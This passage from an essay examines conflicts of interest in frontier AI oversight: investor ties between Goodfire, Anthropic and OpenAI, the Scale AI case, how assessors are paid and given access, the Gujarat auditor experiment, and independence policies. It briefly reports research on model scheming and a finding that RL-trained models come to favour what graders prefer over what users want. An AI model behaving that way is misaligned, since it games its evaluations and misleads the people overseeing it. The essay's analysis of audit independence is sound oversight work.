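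Menlo's position may matter more than Anthropic's. Menlo invested in all three of Goodfire's rounds and is also a large investor in Anthropic. Das, the Menlo partner on Goodfire's board, has a legal duty to act in Goodfire's interest, and directors normally stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict. But board papers usually describe a company's biggest contracts, so unless the board has arranged otherwise, Das could be reading about Goodfire's work for OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

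Goodfire also lists Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, among its partners. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, invested in Goodfire's Series B, and the foundation he co-founded, Schmidt Sciences, donates to Transluce. Goodfire and Transluce, two of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot, therefore have a backer in common.

### The sale that didn't happen

OpenAI and Goodfire discussed "a possible acquisition or partnership", according to The Information. Goodfire reportedly declined to be acquired because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, and the two companies announced a partnership in November. Mowshowitz invites readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives.

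Goodfire's owners may have had financial reasons to refuse the sale, as well as a wish to stay independent. At the reported price of $5 billion, the investors who had put in $150 million in February would have received about $600 million, and the founders would have become very rich. They turned this down, and Goodfire can still work with every developer. But they may have expected the company's price, which had quadrupled in about six months, to keep rising. Some owners also had reasons to dislike this particular buyer. Anthropic would not have wanted its rival to own a leading interpretability company, and Menlo had far more to lose from a weaker Anthropic than most of Goodfire's shareholders did.

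There is no sign that either of them blocked a sale. The Information reports only that OpenAI "explored" one, so OpenAI may never have made a formal offer. Still, the refusal is evidence of independence from OpenAI, but not from Anthropic.

### Owned by one developer, working for another

One frontier developer now owns part of Goodfire, which also does confidential work for a second. The second developer presumably pays for that work, but neither it nor Goodfire has published the financial terms.

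People who monitor and debug an OpenAI training run learn things that OpenAI would not want Anthropic to know, such as which data caused trouble, what the run rewarded and how the model's design shows up in its activations. Knowing why a run failed is especially valuable. Suppose OpenAI spends $20 million (an invented sum) on a run that collapses, and Goodfire finds out why. The reason might fit in one sentence, and a competitor that learned it could avoid wasting the same amount.

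A contract can forbid Goodfire's researchers to repeat that sentence, but they will still remember it. The next time another customer's run collapses, the same explanation will be the first one they think of. This is awkward for Goodfire, which sells itself on carrying lessons from one model to another. Many useful findings combine a general method with details of a particular customer's model. OpenAI would probably not mind if Goodfire reused a better way of labelling neurons, but it would object strongly to Goodfire reusing what those neurons had revealed about its training data.

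Goodfire's contract with OpenAI and Anthropic's stake in Goodfire do not offset each other, because they affect different decisions. Income from OpenAI gives Goodfire a reason to be gentle in what it publishes about OpenAI's models. Anthropic's stake gives it a much weaker reason to be harsh about those models or careless with OpenAI's secrets. A supplier could act on both incentives, publishing nothing unfavorable about its customer while letting a shareholder learn the customer's secrets.

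Goodfire has taken normal precautions with data. In May 2026 it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which outside accountants check over a period of months that a company's security controls work. That should reassure a customer worried about intruders or careless file handling, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher on the OpenAI project may work for Anthropic next. Goodfire's early statement on safety described how it filtered out harmful features and vetted researchers who wanted to study them, but did not mention conflicts of interest. Law firms and banks that serve rival clients assign them separate teams and stop the teams from sharing files. Goodfire may well have promised OpenAI the same separation, but it would help if it said so publicly.

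### How Scale AI's customers reacted to Meta

Customers sometimes leave when a competitor buys into their supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which sold labelled training data to many of the leading developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. Google had accounted for about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but said it had begun doing so before the deal. In July Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, which its new chief executive blamed on expanding too fast.

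Nobody had shown that Scale passed anything to Meta, and Scale said it would protect customers' data. But the risk alone was enough to worry customers, because a developer's orders for labelled data reveal which abilities it is trying to improve, and its competitors would like to know that.

Goodfire's case differs from Scale's. On the middle estimate above, Meta's percentage stake in Scale was about 140 times Anthropic's in Goodfire, and Anthropic did not hire Goodfire's chief executive. Scale's customers could also switch easily because several other companies sold labelled data, while very few sell interpretability. OpenAI also did the opposite of what Google did, inviting Goodfire in when it knew about Anthropic's stake.

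Scale is a better guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, since other developers would have had the same reason to leave that Google had with Scale. Developers seem willing to tolerate a competitor's small stake in a supplier, but not a competitor's control of it. However, they are judging the danger to their own secrets and have no particular reason to care whether a supplier is honest with the public.

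### Looking for findings that a tie has changed

A supplier might soften a finding because a developer owns shares in it, pays it fees or hires it for other work besides an assessment, or because staff move between the two. All four ties exist in this field, but there is no documented case of any of them changing what a supplier of interpretability tools or an assessor reported about a frontier model.

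There is little evidence on whether ownership biases suppliers. Nearly all of Goodfire's published research is on open models, so it has issued no assessment of Claude that could be checked for bias. The closest thing to a test is Cammarata's essay on neurons, which Goodfire published even though it attacked a view that Anthropic's researchers had done much to establish. But this is a weak test, because a dispute about method doesn't drive away Anthropic's customers, as a report that Claude deceives people might.

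Fees have a longer record. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to favourable results. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but no payment clause could stop a developer from giving its next contract to whichever assessor was more agreeable last time.

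Apollo was working under contract to Anthropic when it advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, so a contract evidently doesn't prevent an assessor from telling a developer something unwelcome in private. Anthropic itself published the advice, so the case is weaker evidence of what Apollo would have done if Anthropic had preferred to keep quiet.

An assessor can also lose control of its report even when the developer doesn't pay it. METR has said in the past that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. But when METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it said it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers would check for confidential information, but communications staff usually look after the company's image.

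Apollo is the clearest case of a supplier assessing a customer it also helps, because OpenAI may have used their joint research on scheming in the training that Apollo is now assessing. American law has prohibited a similar overlap of roles in accounting since 2002. A firm that audits a listed company may not also keep its books or design its financial systems, because it would then be checking its own work.

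Apollo's record with OpenAI suggests that years of collaboration have not made it reluctant to criticise. According to Apollo Research, the joint research also produced a finding unflattering to OpenAI: as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for, or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. Apollo also complained publicly about access in December. Selling its monitoring tool, Watcher, to OpenAI would add another tie, but there is no public sign of a sale.

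Staff have moved from developers to suppliers, from suppliers to developers, and between suppliers. According to Menlo Ventures, Goodfire's McGrath co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Cammarata started OpenAI's with Chris Olah, and Lee Sharkey, who was at Goodfire by April 2025, co-founded Apollo Research. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI. Endorsements can also come from future colleagues. Goodfire's seed announcement introduced Cammarata as a leading researcher formerly at OpenAI and quoted him calling its team the best one for the job, and eight months later he was on that team.

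Such moves bring knowledge as well as bias, since someone who has worked on OpenAI's models knows what to ask for. Having a friend inside the developer doesn't necessarily make an assessor more lenient either. Before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, he was its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, NPR reports. He now argues that embedded auditors need employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Ties to a future employer are more worrying, because an assessor has nothing to disclose until the job offer arrives.

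The absence of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because an assessor who drops a line of inquiry or softens a harsh sentence usually leaves no record of it. To detect the bias, someone would have to independently repeat a sample of the assessments and compare the results, which nobody has done for frontier AI.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Economists have tested whether changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects their pollution reports. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire and pay private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at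 random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. This means more than half of the plants that passed should have failed. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy their clients.

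Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time also reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence available that the way an auditor is chosen and paid can corrupt its findings without anyone outside noticing. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show that central payment would have worked without random assignment or repeat measurements. Assessing AI also differs from auditing plants in several ways. Particulate limits are numerical, and two engineers with the same equipment should get about the same reading, but competent assessors could easily disagree about whether training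 gave a model an incentive to deceive. Gujarat had a regulator that could punish plants, which is presumably why they cleaned up. It also had hundreds of plants, while there are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations able to assess them, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two assessors. An assessor that lost a developer as a client would have few others to turn to, whereas a plant's auditor could find another client nearby.

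In one way, repeat checks would be easier with AI than with smoke, which changes every day. A second team can run the same test on exactly the same checkpoint, but like the first team, it needs the developer's permission.

### Company charters and independence policies

Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation is the weakest of the available protections. It lets directors weigh the company's stated purpose against shareholders' profits, which may have made it easier to refuse OpenAI. It doesn't oblige them to publish anything or turn any customer away. In Delaware, where most such companies register, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to make directors balance the two. That would exclude Anthropic, on the estimates above, and anyone who owns no shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, and few people would accept that as a reason not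 to audit them.

Under its written independence policy, Transluce refuses money that comes with editorial control or puts a subject off limits, and it holds no shares in developers. Its staff must report conflicts of interest, and nobody with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, may evaluate that developer's systems. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

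The last of these rules will be useful in the OpenAI pilot. Anthropic's employees gave Transluce far more in 2025 than OpenAI's did, so a suspicious reader might expect Transluce to be too hard on OpenAI. The gifts were unrestricted, and an employee who gives to an outside watchdog may well want it to be strict. Still, much of that money probably came from the rise in Anthropic's share price, so Transluce's income may depend on that price even though it holds no Anthropic shares.

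Transluce's policy has gaps. It counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave. If an engineer left Anthropic in March and donated $500,000 of shares in April, the donation would not count toward the percentage that Transluce publishes. The policy also sets no upper limit on developers' money and does not define a "significant" interest. But it does treat the OpenAI Foundation, one of the field's largest new donors, as a developer, so the figures would have to include a grant from the foundation.

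Another auditor, AVERI, is stricter about cash. It refuses money from frontier companies and their executives, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, said AVERI had taken no compensation. AVERI does accept credits for using models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

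Whether credits are a serious tie depends on the work. Consider a study of 50,000 conversations, about the size of Transluce's on mental distress. If each conversation used 20,000 tokens at $10 per million (both rough guesses), the models' answers would cost

50,000 × 20,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $10,000.

Simulated users and judges might triple that cost. An assessor with a budget in the millions could pay for the computing itself and owe nobody anything. But it would still depend on the developer if the work needed checkpoints or activations, which stay on the developer's machines whoever pays. The developer's power then comes from its ability to cut off access, much more than from the price of computing.

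Cooling-off periods limit a developer's ability to hire an evaluator soon after a favourable report. In American accounting, an audit firm has to give up a client if someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer within a year. A one-year rule for OpenAI's pilot would restrict the six people on Apollo's team and a handful of others, which seems a small burden. The burden would be heavy if the rule covered all interpretability researchers, because there are so few of them. The rule also wouldn't address ties between organisations, such as Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI.

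### Pooled payment

MINT reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits on a large scale. This would be the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy. An assessment like Apollo's takes six people four months, or two person-years. Assuming $600,000 a year per person, including overheads, it would cost $1.2 million. Four of these a year at each of the six companies in the White House agreement would cost $28.8 million, or $4.8 million per company. Frontier developers could easily afford that, and it is more than twice what Transluce sought for its whole budget in its last appeal.

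Choosing who allocates the money is the harder problem. If the six companies run the pool through their own industry body, they are still the customer, and an assessor that embarrasses one of them has to worry about losing work from the other five. Fenwick was in a similar position when it lost money by publishing. Someone else would have to choose the assessor for each company and, ideally, commission a second team to repeat some of the work. A government agency could do both without running any tests itself.

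Whoever writes the rules will also have a stake in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices, and its co-authors include staff of Apollo Research and METR, who would be among the first to get the work. They are also among the few people who know how to do it. A funding pool could pay them the same whether or not the developer liked the report, but it could not give them access, so a developer that disliked one report could still restrict access for the next.
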